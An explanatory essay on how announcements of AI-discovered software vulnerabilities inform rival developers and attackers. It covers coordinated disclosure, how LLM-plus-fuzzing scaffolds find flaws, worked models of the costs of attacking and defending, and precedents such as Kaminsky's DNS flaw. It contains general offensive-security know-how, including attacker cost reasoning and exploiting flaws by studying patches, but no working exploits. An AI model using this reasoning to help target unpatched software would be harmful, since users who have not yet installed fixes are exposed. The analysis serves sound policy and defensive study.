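# How announcing AI-found software flaws informs rival developers and attackers

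## What is made public when an AI system finds a software flaw

Large programs contain mistakes that an outsider could use to break into them, and security researchers try to find those mistakes before criminals and spies do. In the mid-2020s AI systems began to take over part of that work. The organisations behind them usually announce the results, as Google did for its flaw-finding agent Big Sleep, the US defence research agency DARPA for its AI Cyber Challenge, and Anthropic for its model Claude Mythos Preview. These announcements mostly serve defence, but they are also read by companies building competing systems and by people who break into computers for money or for a government. How much these readers learn depends on what the announcement contains.

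### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software that someone could use to make the software do something its owner does not allow. An exploit is the working code or input that uses the mistake to carry out an attack. Finding a flaw and building an exploit take different skills, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points out that an attacker needs both. News that an AI system "found a flaw" can therefore mean anything from a harmless crash to full control of a machine.

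A patch changes the program to remove the flaw, but it protects users only once they install it. Confirmed flaws usually get a CVE, a public identification number with a short record, so that everyone can refer to the same flaw by the same name. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), a guide by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and American, Japanese, Dutch and British partners, urges software makers to assign a CVE even to flaws their own staff discover.

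"Zero-day" has several meanings. Anthropic uses it for flaws that the software's developers did not know about. *Improving Definitions of Common Terms*, from Carnegie Mellon University's vulnerability coordination centre (CERT/CC), records two common senses: a flaw that becomes public before the vendor knows of it, and a flaw that becomes public before a fix exists. In Shostack + Associates' *Vulnerability Finding*, the consultant Adam Shostack dismisses AI companies' use of the word as marketing copy, since every flaw is new to somebody when it is discovered. He has a point, but the term is worth keeping for a flaw that had no available fix when someone found or used it, because users who hear about such a flaw have nothing to install.

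### From private report to public details

Under coordinated disclosure, the researcher first tells the maintainer privately and publishes details only after a fix is available or a deadline passes. Until then, those who know of the flaw keep it secret under what is called an embargo. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. Because public awareness comes before deployment, the public hears of a flaw before everyone has installed the fix.

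Google's in-house team for finding software flaws publishes them on fixed deadlines, which Google Project Zero (2019) sets out in a policy it has since updated. The team sends the vendor a detailed private report and gives it 90 days to fix the flaw. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team publishes the technical details 30 days later. Otherwise it publishes them at day 90, or after a grace period of up to 14 days if a patch is nearly ready. For flaws that attackers are already using, the deadline is seven days. The team adopted deadlines after more than a decade of letting vendors choose the date, when many fixes took over six months and some never came. Of 1,927 reports from February 2015 to July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and 238 more within the grace period, so only 60 went public with no patch available.

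A patch also reveals information about the flaw it fixes. Attackers compare the old and new versions of a program, and Google Project Zero has seen them recover the full details quickly even when the vendor and researcher tried to withhold them. The team regards a public patch to open-source software as usually equivalent to public disclosure of the flaw. CISA and its partners warn that keeping a flaw secret for longer also has risks, because attackers may find it independently during a long embargo, and an embargo with many participants is more likely to leak.

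### How an AI system looks for flaws

The typical system puts a language model inside a scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, splits up the work and checks the results. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple one. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and prompt the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a mistake might be and runs the program to test the guess, repeating these steps until it writes a report or stops without finding one. Many copies run in parallel on different files, and a final copy reads the reports and discards the trivial ones. When a mistake involves the handling of memory, a standard checking tool flags the resulting crash, which separates real flaws from plausible but false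 ones without a person having to read every guess. Other kinds of mistake, such as a faulty login rule, may not cause a crash and are harder to confirm.

Fuzzing, the older automated method, runs a program on enormous numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and records which ones crash it, without any understanding of the code. It is cheap to run and has found many flaws, but it often misses those in code that runs only under an unlikely combination of conditions.

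In practice, developers combine fuzzing with language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the seven finalists of the AI Cyber Challenge, all cyber reasoning systems, which find and repair vulnerabilities fully automatically. Five teams used both fuzzing and language models to search for flaws directly. The other two relied mainly on fuzzing for the search and used the models for supporting tasks, such as writing the inputs a fuzzer starts from. *FuzzingBrain V2* (2026) describes a newer hybrid, in which a model marks suspicious points in the code and a fuzzer helps to test them. The system found 41 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 19 open-source projects, 26 of which the maintainers had confirmed. An announcement that an AI found a flaw can therefore describe quite different divisions of work between model and fuzzer, and a reader who wants to copy the result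 needs to know which was used.

### Five pieces of information

An announcement can carry five separate pieces of information, and whoever writes it can release some and hold back the rest. Take an invented company, Larkfield, and an invented open-source document viewer, Quillpage. Larkfield's announcement might begin:

> Our AI system has found a serious, previously unknown vulnerability in widely used software.

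So far readers learn only that it can be done. The sentence is an existence proof, a demonstration that something is possible, which informs others even without the method. Its force depends on the target and on whether readers believe it. One flaw in a neglected tool proves little, while flaws in every major operating system and web browser, which is what Anthropic announced for Mythos Preview, prove a good deal more. Larkfield could stop there, or it could add the method:

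> A language model read the source code one file at a time and tested each suspicion by running the program.

A competent engineer could build a rough version of the scaffold from that sentence. A rival would still lack the main component if the result depended on a model that only Larkfield has. If an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download and run, would work, the rival would have nearly everything needed to reproduce the result.

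The third piece is the place:

> The flaw is in the part of Quillpage that decodes embedded fonts.

Willis (2025) introduced a trial in which Project Zero publishes the vendor's name, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. Big Sleep joined the trial. Willis calls the notice "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers". The team's policy is based on the reasoning that all complex software has flaws, so knowing that one exists in a given component does not materially help an attacker. That seems right for a single notice but is less convincing for the whole list. On 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* listed 44 unfixed reports still within their deadlines, 25 of which named Apple's image codecs, the code that decodes picture files. The entries don't describe the flaws, but anyone reading the list can see where a skilled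 team keeps finding them.

Next comes the cost:

> The whole search took 400 runs and cost about $9,000.

A published price helps a reader decide whether a similar search is worth trying. Shostack expects attackers to make this calculation by setting a budget per zero-day. He thinks they have an advantage because false alarms trouble them less than they trouble a developer, who must investigate each one. It matters which price is published. If the one run that found the flaw cost $25, Larkfield could truthfully publish that number, but it would mislead readers because nobody knows in advance which of the 400 runs will succeed. Carlini and colleagues give the same caution about a single-run figure of their own.

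Last come the details of the flaw itself:

> The decoder copies font data into memory without checking that it fits.

This sentence names the type of mistake. A fuller account could also identify the faulty lines of code, supply an input that crashes the program, or include a working exploit. Google Project Zero publishes demonstration code, but argues that in almost all cases an attacker would still have substantial work to do, partly because a real attack often requires several flaws chained together. If Quillpage's patch is already public, the sentence adds little to what a patient reader could work out from the patch.

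The five pieces of information also stay useful for different lengths of time. The flaw's location and details lose their value to attackers as users install the fix. The fact that an AI system can find such a flaw, the method and the cost remain just as useful to rivals and others after Quillpage is patched, because they concern the ability to find flaws in general.

### Who reads it

Quillpage's maintainers should learn nothing new from the announcement, because they received the private report weeks earlier. The maintainers of other document viewers may learn a lot, particularly if they borrowed the same font decoder. They can also expect to receive more vulnerability reports. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates such reports for large open-source projects, describes a process "bursting at the seams" from the volume already arriving.

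Users mainly need to know that a fix exists or is on its way. So do companies that build other people's code into their products. Willis says the main reason for the early notices is that a supplier may have a fix ready long before the maker of the finished device passes it on. Governments read disclosures as regulators and, increasingly, as recipients of the vulnerability reports. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a legal briefing, describes Gold Eagle, a US clearinghouse that takes in AI-generated vulnerability reports, validates them and removes duplicates. It also notes that New York's financial regulator has advised firms to review whether they find and fix flaws fast enough.

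Rival developers care most about feasibility, method and cost, since they want a system like Larkfield's and have little use for a flaw in Quillpage. Attackers can use all five. They can use the flaw's location and details to attack Quillpage before its users have patched it, and the other three to decide whether to start their own search.

### How much sooner

Some of these readers will later do what Larkfield did, though not necessarily because of the announcement. Suppose Larkfield publishes in March and a rival shows a similar system six months later, in September. If the rival would otherwise have finished in October, the announcement brought its system forward by one month; if it would otherwise have needed until the following September, by a year. If T₁ is the date on which a reader gains the ability after the announcement, and T₀ is the date on which the same reader would have gained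 it without one, the acceleration is T₀ − T₁. Anyone can look up T₁, at least when the reader goes public, but T₀ is always an estimate.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) use the term "counterfactual possession" for the idea that a would-be attacker would get the knowledge even if nobody published it. The more likely this is, the less publication changes. They conclude that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Project Zero defends its disclosure deadlines by arguing that anyone able to turn one of its reports into a reliable attack could usually have managed without the report, which implies that this zone is nearly empty.

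AI could upset that argument in two ways. First, if models make it easy to turn a report or a patch into an exploit, many more people can use what a researcher publishes. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* makes this point and recommends that researchers push for shorter timelines instead of waiting the full 90 days. Second, if models make flaws just as easy to find, the flaw was barely a secret before the researcher reported it. Stanley, quoted in Tarreau's *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (2026), leaned toward this view, admitting to being tempted to treat anything found with a language model as trivial for others to find, and to give up on embargoes for it. Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron had already asserted in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, on Schneier on Security, that withholding details no longer keeps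 attackers from exploiting a flaw, though they offered no test of the claim.

The phrase "without the announcement" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Larkfield alone kept quiet, or that every company did. Shevlane and Dafoe reject the excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same thing, and tell researchers to ask which decision they would want the whole field to adopt. This matters for measurement because, if ten companies each assume that the other nine will announce anyway, each can estimate its own effect as near zero, even if the ten announcements together advanced attackers' progress by a year.

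There is therefore no dispute that some imitation follows an announcement. The open question is how much sooner rivals and attackers become able to find flaws, or reach a particular flaw, than they would have if the announcement had contained less or had never been made.

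## Theory: why knowing that something is possible can help others do it

Larkfield's shortest announcement told readers only that an AI system had found a serious flaw. Even that little can help an imitator, according to an early argument about the atomic bomb. In *Communication, Secrecy, and Social Policy*, a chapter of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already "some fifty per cent of his way" to it. He compared research to codebreaking, where the most useful thing to know about a message is that it isn't gibberish. The fifty per cent is a figure of speech, not a measurement. Wiener expected others to build the bomb within a few years because many countries already had able scientists and laboratories, and a reader without them would have gained little from the news.

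### Bostrom's kinds of hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) generalized this worry in *Information Hazards*. He defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, and sorts such hazards partly by the form in which the information spreads. Five of these forms are relevant to a flaw found by AI.

An idea hazard is a risk created by a general idea, even without a detailed specification. Bostrom includes existence proofs in this category because they can make replication more likely. Larkfield's opening sentence and one-line summary of the method both belong here. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in Quillpage's case, the faulty lines of code and an input that crashes the program.

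Attention hazards are easier to overlook because the information may already be public. Bostrom points out that an adversary "faces a vast search task" in choosing among countless ways of doing harm, so anyone who points to a promising one shortens the search. Naming Quillpage's font decoder does this on a small scale. Publicity about AI bug-finding in general may do so on a larger scale, for criminals who had read about the technique but never thought it worth their time.

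A template hazard comes from an example that others copy. Bostrom mentions processes and organisational structures that a competitor might imitate, and Larkfield's way of dividing work between a few security researchers and many parallel runs would qualify. A signaling hazard arises when a message reveals something about its sender. Bostrom's examples mostly concern reputation, but the category also fits a company that announces a flaw and thereby reveals how capable its unreleased model is.

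*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a formal model of a race between AI companies, assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a deployment lag. An announcement made before release would shorten that lag. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) warns that sharing test results before release may show competitors that they are behind and lead them to rush their products and spend less time on safety.

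Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the idea is valuable. He states that he only catalogues the harms of information and does not weigh them against its benefits.

### What decides whether publication helps attackers or defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe try to weigh how much publication helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. They consider whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether attackers have the skill and resources to use it. For defenders, they consider how many more people would work on a defence because of publication, whether an effective defence exists, and how hard it is to spread.

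By this test, disclosing a software flaw usually favours defenders. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks and send it to millions of machines at little cost per machine. Fixing a flaw in a master-key lock may require replacing hardware in every affected building. A vaccine against a new pathogen takes time to develop and distribute, and there is no comparable fix for nuclear weapons. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore caution AI researchers against adopting the disclosure practices of computer security, where publication often favours defence for reasons that may not hold elsewhere.

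AI bug-finding falls on both sides of Shevlane and Dafoe's distinction. Publishing a flaw's details often favours defence once a fix exists. But knowing that AI can find such flaws, and how, remains useful after the patch, so Shevlane and Dafoe would not presume that publishing this knowledge favours defence. Defenders can partly protect against the method by running it first on all important software and fixing what it finds, but that is far more work than shipping one patch. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses vulnerability detection as an example of a defensive tool that may also help attackers, and treats how to steer the balance as an open question.

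### Deciding whether to build a system

A simple investment model shows how an existence proof could change what a reader does. Let p be the reader's belief that AI bug-finding will work for them, V the payoff if it does, and c the cost of building the system. The reader builds if

pV > c.

Suppose V is $2 million and c is $500,000. At p = 0.1 the expected payoff is $200,000, so the reader doesn't build. At p = 0.9 it is $1.8 million, so the reader builds. The decision changes at p = c/V, which here is 0.25.

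Even a modestly convincing announcement can bring a sceptic to that threshold. By Bayes' rule, a reader who starts at p = 0.1 reaches 0.25 on hearing evidence that is three times as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. Reaching 0.9 takes evidence that is 81 times as likely. An announcement from a company with a reputation for exaggeration might raise the reader's estimate to 0.25 but not to 0.9, and the reader would still be on the point of building.

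Other information in an announcement affects different terms. A description of the method lowers c, because the reader can skip some dead ends. If c fell to $150,000, the reader would build even at p = 0.1. A published price can raise or lower the reader's estimate of c.

The model assumes that the reader is indifferent to risk, must commit the whole sum at once, and gets the same payoff however many others build. Dropping the last assumption can reverse the result. If Larkfield and its imitators have already taken most of the customers, or found most of the easy flaws, V might be only $500,000. The expected payoff at p = 0.9 is then $450,000, and the reader stays out despite being nearly sure the method works.

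The assumption of a single commitment matters even more. Suppose a $50,000 pilot would reliably reveal whether the method works. At p = 0.1, the pilot has an expected return of 0.1 × ($2 million − $500,000), or $150,000. That exceeds its cost, so it is worth running without any announcement. The existence proof then saves the reader the cost of the pilot and the weeks it takes. This seriously limits the argument in any field where trying a method is cheap, including the use of language models on source code.

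Belief also changes while a reader waits. Song and Zhao (2016), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, model two firms that don't know whether a problem is solvable and pay to keep working on it. Each firm's belief falls as time passes without success. As long as both firms would disclose a success immediately, the belief after time t is

p(t) = αe^(−2Ht) / (αe^(−2Ht) + 1 − α),

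where α is the starting belief and H is the rate at which each firm would succeed if the problem were solvable. The 2 is there because each firm learns from the other's silence as well as from its own failure. Take α = 0.5 and H = 1 per year, so that a solvable problem would take one firm working alone a year on average. Belief drops below 0.25 in the seventh month and reaches about 0.12 after a year. If either firm then disclosed a solution, it would jump to 1.

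News of success therefore has its largest effect on a rival that is about to give up. Without that news, T₀, the date on which the rival would have gained the ability, could be years away or never come. Song and Zhao also find that a firm which succeeds shortly before its rival would quit prefers to say nothing and wait for the rival to leave, so firms that reason this way stay silent when an announcement would help a competitor most. Their model fits AI bug-finding only loosely. Disclosure in the model gives the rival the solution itself, and the model leaves out customers, investors and the duty to warn users, all of which give a company reasons to announce anyway.

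### Searching for a particular flaw

Suppose an attacker wants to exploit Larkfield's discovery before the patch arrives and knows that one of 200 equally likely codebases contains the flaw. Searching each codebase costs $20,000, roughly the figure Anthropic reported for its search of the operating system OpenBSD. If the attacker searches them one at a time, finding the flaw takes on average (200 + 1)/2 = 100.5 searches, which cost about $2.01 million. If the announcement names the codebase, the attacker needs only one search, which costs $20,000.

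If the flaw is worth $2 million to the attacker, the blind search would lose $10,000 on average and the guided one would earn $1.98 million. But the hundredfold saving depends on the assumptions, which the table varies one at a time.

| Assumption | Expected cost without the name | Expected cost with the name |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $2,010,000 | $20,000 |
| A sweep of the right codebase finds the flaw only half the time | $6,010,000 | $40,000 |
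| The attacker already gives ten codebases a combined 90% chance | $310,000 | $20,000 |
| Twenty codebases contain a suitable flaw and any one will do | $191,000 | $20,000 |
| A sweep costs $200 | $20,100 | $200 |

Unreliable sweeps make the name more valuable, because an attacker without it has to search all 200 codebases again after a failure. Prior knowledge reduces its value, and experienced attackers have plenty of it because code that decodes complicated files has a long record of flaws. The fourth row matters most for criminals who aren't specifically interested in Quillpage, because the name would save them no work if all 200 codebases contained a usable flaw.

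If sweeps are cheap, the ratio stays almost the same, but the saving shrinks to $19,900, which would rarely decide whether an attack goes ahead. The model also leaves out time. An attacker who can pay $4 million to run 200 sweeps at once finishes in the time one sweep takes, even without the name, so knowing the name saves very little time. It saves nearly two years on average for an attacker who can afford only one sweep a week.

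### Readers who already know

The strongest objection to the investment model is that its starting belief may be wrong. If a rival already puts p at 0.6, its expected payoff is $1.2 million, well above the cost, so an announcement that raises p to 0.9 doesn't change its decision. Wiener's own example, the atomic bomb, can be used against him, because scientists began working on it before anyone had demonstrated a working bomb. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that teams in many countries knew in advance that the technology might have tremendous implications and tried to build it.

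Even then, an announcement might convince the person who approves the budget, whose p is the one that matters, even if engineers have spent a year failing to. A rival that was already building may also build faster or spend more after learning that it is behind, an effect the yes-or-no model leaves out. Both effects should weaken with repetition. For example, a first announcement might raise p from 0.1 to 0.9, while a tenth might raise it from 0.97 to 0.98.

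Attackers may know more than the public does, as Soviet bomb scientists did. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a reader's notes on a history of the hydrogen bomb, quotes a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of reports, most of them classified American ones, in the intelligence service's safes. For someone with that access, p is already close to 1 and the stolen method has lowered c, so a public announcement hardly brings the work forward. If the attacker already has the particular flaw, the announcement may be bad news, because it means a patch is coming. The attacker will probably use the flaw quickly, while it still works.

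Shevlane and Dafoe make this point more generally, drawing on the legal scholar Peter Swire. Secrecy protects best against a first attack, and less well when attackers can try repeatedly, learn from each attempt and share what they learn. Popular software meets all these conditions, since anyone can attack a private copy as often as they like.

The objection is sound for the best-informed readers but weak as a claim about everybody. Suppose 100 groups want to attack Quillpage's users. Ten already know what the announcement contains, and 60 couldn't use it. The announcement saves no time for those 70, but it could save months for the other 30, who make up Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". An average over all 100 would hide this difference. The publisher can't tell which groups are which, and has an incentive to believe that the ten are typical.

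### Defenders hear the same news

Announcements also persuade defenders to act. Defenders' costs differ from an attacker's because the maintainers of each of the 200 codebases need to sweep only their own, which costs $20,000 whether or not anyone names the codebase with the flaw. Suppose a flaw would cost one project's users $200,000, and the maintainers think a sweep has a 5% chance of finding it and preventing that loss. The expected benefit is $10,000, less than the cost of the sweep, so they do nothing. If the announcement raises their estimate to 50%, the expected benefit is $100,000 and the sweep is worth paying for, provided that the maintainers take their users' losses into account and have the money, which many volunteer projects don't.

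Silence can therefore delay the defence as well. Wiener recalled that three secret wartime military projects each needed the same kind of equation, and that secrecy forced them to make the equivalent of three independent discoveries. He estimated the delay at six months to a year, probably more. He thought having adequate knowledge was normally both harder and more important than keeping it from an enemy.

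How much an announcement speeds up attackers is therefore a poor measure of harm on its own, because the announcement may also lead to users being protected sooner. Suppose that without an announcement attackers would be ready in month 12 and users protected in month 15, leaving users exposed for three months. If the announcement moves those dates to months 6 and 7, attackers are ready six months sooner but users are exposed for only one month. If it moves them to months 6 and 12, exposure doubles to six months, because users are protected only three months sooner.

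In a formal treatment, *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) suggest that helping attackers and defenders equally tends to favour attackers. They first list three conditions under which coordinated disclosure worked: attackers did not already know the flaw, vendors patched faster than others rediscovered it, and turning a patch into an exploit took longer than updating most machines. They argue that AI weakens all three. They then model an AI company that decides when defenders and attackers each get its new model. An attacker must find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender must find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it.

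The model assumes that each step has a fixed probability of succeeding each week, so the expected wait for a step is one divided by that probability. For Claude Mythos Preview, the weekly rates are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for building an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping the patch takes one week. With a single flaw and both sides using Mythos Preview, the attacker needs about 7.1 weeks on average to find the flaw and build an exploit, while the defender needs 10.2 to find, patch, test and ship. If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attack takes 11.7 weeks and the defender ships first.

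In Landolt and colleagues' solution of the full game, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 when both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview together, while defenders' welfare hardly changes. Giving defenders Mythos Preview first lowers the frequency to 0.26. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its size, because the success rates are estimates by five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1. The best length of the head start (24 weeks in the main case) also depends on the researchers' own assumption about the cost of delay, for which no public data exist.

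The game also concerns access to a model, whereas an announcement mainly changes how willing people are to search for flaws. Allowing for that difference, news that reaches everyone on the same day resembles a simultaneous release, in which both sides start together and the defender has more to do. A private report to maintainers some weeks earlier resembles the defender's head start in the game.

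Landolt and colleagues also discuss the economist Canann's finding that disclosure improves welfare only if zero-days are so cheap that attackers would attack anyway and enough users still install the patch. The $200 sweep in the table suggests that cheap AI search makes the first condition easier to meet, because a hint then saves an attacker little. But cheap search doesn't make users install patches sooner.

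## Precedents from before AI bug-finding

Four cases, from Victorian locks to an early large language model, offer some evidence of how people act on news that something is possible. The best documented is a flaw in the internet's naming system, because most of the events happened in public within a month.

### Kaminsky's flaw in the naming system, 2008

The domain name system, or DNS, translates names such as google.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a way to make DNS servers store false addresses, which would let an attacker send people to fake websites or intercept their email. As MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008) recounts, the mistake was in the design of the protocol, so it affected many companies' products. Engineers from Microsoft, Cisco and other suppliers met in secret that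 March. They chose a patch that would hide the flaw's exact nature, since attackers study patches, and their companies all released it on 8 July.

Kaminsky announced the flaw the same day but withheld the details, which he planned to present on 6 August at the Black Hat security conference. In *An Astonishing Collaboration*, he asked other researchers not to speculate publicly for about thirty days. Anyone who worked out the flaw and told him privately could join him on stage at another conference, Defcon.

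Besides revealing that a flaw existed, the announcement named the protocol. The patch made forged replies harder to pass off as real. Together, these details pointed experts towards an old family of attacks. However, Rich (2008), in *Dan Kaminsky Discovers Fundamental Issue In DNS*, reported that the fix did not immediately reveal the flaw. Kaminsky (2008), in *Black Ops 2008*, the slides for a later talk, described two of the three weaknesses behind the attack as "kind of known" already. He also put the time to the first independent discovery at about two days.

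That finder kept quiet, but others wanted to discuss the flaw openly. On 20 July Aitel (2008), who moderated a security mailing list, promised to approve any post with real information or theories about it. The German researcher Halvar Flake posted a guess to the list on 21 July, 13 days after the announcement. In *DNS Speculation*, Flake (2008) said he had done almost no work on network protocols. He was preparing for an exam and had spent a few minutes every other evening reading a beginner's text on DNS.

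Flake argued that silence delayed attackers less than people thought. He supposed that someone with a general security background would need N days to work out the flaw, and that a clever criminal with money at stake would need a quarter of that. If N were four, the criminal would need one day, while the public believed it had thirty. Only open speculation, he argued, would give anyone an idea of N.

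Later that day a full explanation appeared on the blog of Matasano Security, whose principal, Thomas Ptacek, had learned the details from Kaminsky. In an apology reproduced in CircleID's *DNS Security Flaw Secret Leaked Prior to Set Date*, Ptacek said the company had prepared the post for the planned talk and published it by mistake. Matasano quickly removed the post, but copies had already spread.

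Accounts differ on how much the leak added. natron (2008), in *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?*, judged Flake's guess "close, but incomplete" and thought Matasano had filled in the rest, whereas Edge (2008), in *Details of the DNS flaw revealed*, treated the post as a confirmation of the guess. Dagon (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, pointed out that even the apology identified which of the many theories was right, so attackers could stop looking. Such a confirmation helps attackers even though it contains no method of its own.

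Exploits followed quickly. On 23 July, Karpenko's *dns exploit module added to metasploit* (2008) alerted server operators that working code was public in Metasploit, a widely used collection of sample attacks for security testing. The first documented attack began on 29 July, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *First Instance of New DNS Exploit Reported* (2008). It sent some AT&T customers in Texas who tried to visit Google to a page that loaded hidden advertisements. Metasploit's maintainer, HD Moore, wrote in Rapid7's *DNS Attacks in the Wild* (2008) that the attack installed no malware and had no operational impact. The Register (2008) reported that the attackers had written their own program instead of using Metasploit's, so they evidently didn't need the published exploit, though they may have needed the leaked explanation.

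If Kaminsky had given the details on 6 August as planned, and exploit writers had again needed two days, their code would have appeared around 8 August. The leak therefore brought public exploit code forward by about 16 days at most, and by less if someone would have written it before 8 August without the leak. Private attacks are harder to date. The Register noted that researchers had seen signs of possible attacks for more than a week before the AT&T case.

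The effect of the announcement may have been much larger. Edge observed that the flaw had gone undetected for around 25 years, and that after the announcement the first finder needed about two days. But few people had been looking for it before July 2008, and the announcement and the patch arrived together, so nobody can say how long the search would have taken with only one of them. A recent parallel is PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in the web language PHP. Word of them got out early in October 2026.

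Withholding the details did give defenders some time. By early August, Kaminsky said, internet providers had protected more than 120 million broadband customers and 70 per cent of Fortune 500 companies had patched, although 30 to 40 per cent of name servers remained vulnerable. Metzger (2008), in *Kaminsky finds DNS exploit*, wasn't surprised that the secret got out but was glad of the extra weeks. The secrecy also meant that administrators had to decide whether to install a disruptive patch, which didn't work properly with some firewalls, without knowing what it was for. Ptacek had publicly doubted that the flaw was serious until Kaminsky explained it to him in private.

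Other researchers then copied this style of announcement. By October, in *This Was Not What I Had In Mind*, Kaminsky (2008) was apologising to journalists for setting a pattern in which someone announces a flaw, withholds the proof and gets headlines about the end of the internet. This is close to what Bostrom calls a template hazard. Kaminsky concluded that partial disclosure makes sense only as a call to action, which requires a patch or some other step users can take. He argued that vendors can't count on writing a patch after the announcement, because someone may work out the attack first.

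### Hobbs and the London locks, 1851

The argument over whether to publish security flaws is much older than software. In the summer of 1851, Alfred Hobbs, an American locksmith and salesman, picked two of the most respected locks in London, as Alexander Gostev of the security company Kaspersky recounts in TechNode Global. Hobbs opened a Chubb "detector" lock on a vault door in 25 minutes. He needed 51 hours, spread over 16 days, to open a Joseph Bramah lock that had hung in a shop window for 61 years beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it.

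The Bramah result showed little more than that the lock could be picked. A burglar couldn't expect 51 undisturbed hours, so the news was mainly useful to lockmakers and their customers. It also wasn't entirely new, since the Encyclopaedia Britannica of 1860 recorded that an earlier version of Bramah's lock had been defeated long before. The Chubb result was more worrying because 25 minutes is short enough for a real burglary.

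Charles Tomlinson's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853) went further and discussed how locks fail. The Linda Hall Library notes that it includes small diagrams of the Bramah and Chubb locks. The book defended such openness on the grounds that "rogues are very keen in their profession" and had little to learn from anything it printed. NYU OSIRIS Lab's *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks, 1853 (excerpt)* reproduces the passage, which people still quote in arguments about disclosure.

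That may be true of professional burglars, but a beginner might still have learned something from the diagrams. To test the claim, one would need to know how often burglars picked these locks before and after 1851.

The effect on the trade is clearer. *Hobbs & Co*, a history of the firm Hobbs founded, credits the affair with forcing British manufacturers to improve their locks. Hobbs also benefited, since his London firm succeeded. But we can't tell from the improvements which kind of information mattered. The manufacturers may have redesigned their locks because the bare result embarrassed them, or because they understood how Hobbs had opened them.

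### The atomic bomb, 1945

The Soviet atomic programme fits Wiener's claim about the value of knowing that an answer exists poorly, although he had the atomic bomb in mind when he made it. According to Time's *Russian Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Academy of Sciences set up a uranium committee in April 1940. The German invasion halted the work in June 1941, and it resumed on a laboratory scale after the battle of Stalingrad in early 1943. Soviet scientists seem to have made up their minds about atomic weapons well before the first American test in July 1945, and the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August can't have given them the idea.

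Six days later the US government published the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth's official account of the project. The Nuclear Museum explains that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had commissioned it in advance. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, Smyth justified publication by arguing that citizens are ultimately responsible for their country's policy, so scientists and engineers outside the project needed enough information to explain the bomb to them.

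Scientists abroad could use the same information. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, members of the Soviet bomb project read a Russian translation of the report, which was also widely available to the Soviet public. In the United States, a group of University of Pennsylvania physicists who had worked on radar and sonar, but not on the bomb, held seminars to work out the physics behind the report. The Princeton Alumni Weekly recounts that they submitted a book manuscript in 1946 and were persuaded to remove its discussion of implosion, then one of the project's most sensitive secrets. Able outsiders could evidently make substantial progress within about a year, although they may also have picked up information from colleagues.

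Espionage had already given the Soviet programme much more detail, and the American reports held by the Soviet intelligence service went far beyond what a single published book could offer. One source was Clarence Hiskey, a chemist who worked on uranium enrichment at Columbia University and, as Pruitt describes on the History Channel's website, passed information to Soviet military intelligence.

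The public use of the bomb may still have mattered to the people who controlled the budget. Hiroshima left no doubt that the weapon worked, whereas stolen documents might have been wrong or planted. The timing fits, because Soviet work stayed on a laboratory scale until the end of the war, but the end of the war also freed people and materials for industrial plants. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and nobody can say how much the stolen reports, the published report and the bombing each contributed.

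### Replicating GPT-3, 2020–2022

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, a language model far larger than its predecessors. The model is now obsolete, but its spread is unusually well documented. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* summarizes Ben Cottier's research on it, which drew on interviews and nine case studies. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the paper. Meta finished OPT-175B, the first successful replication of GPT-3, in May 2022, about two years after the paper.

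It can be hard to tell from outside how quickly a rival imitated a result. DeepMind didn't publish its Gopher paper until December 2021, a year after the model was ready, so an observer relying on publication dates would have put DeepMind 19 months behind OpenAI instead of seven.

Cottier found that followers were held back by different things. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but they hadn't realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve as they grow. They learned this from the news of GPT-3's success. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, already understood it but didn't have enough computing power, and its attempt at replication failed.

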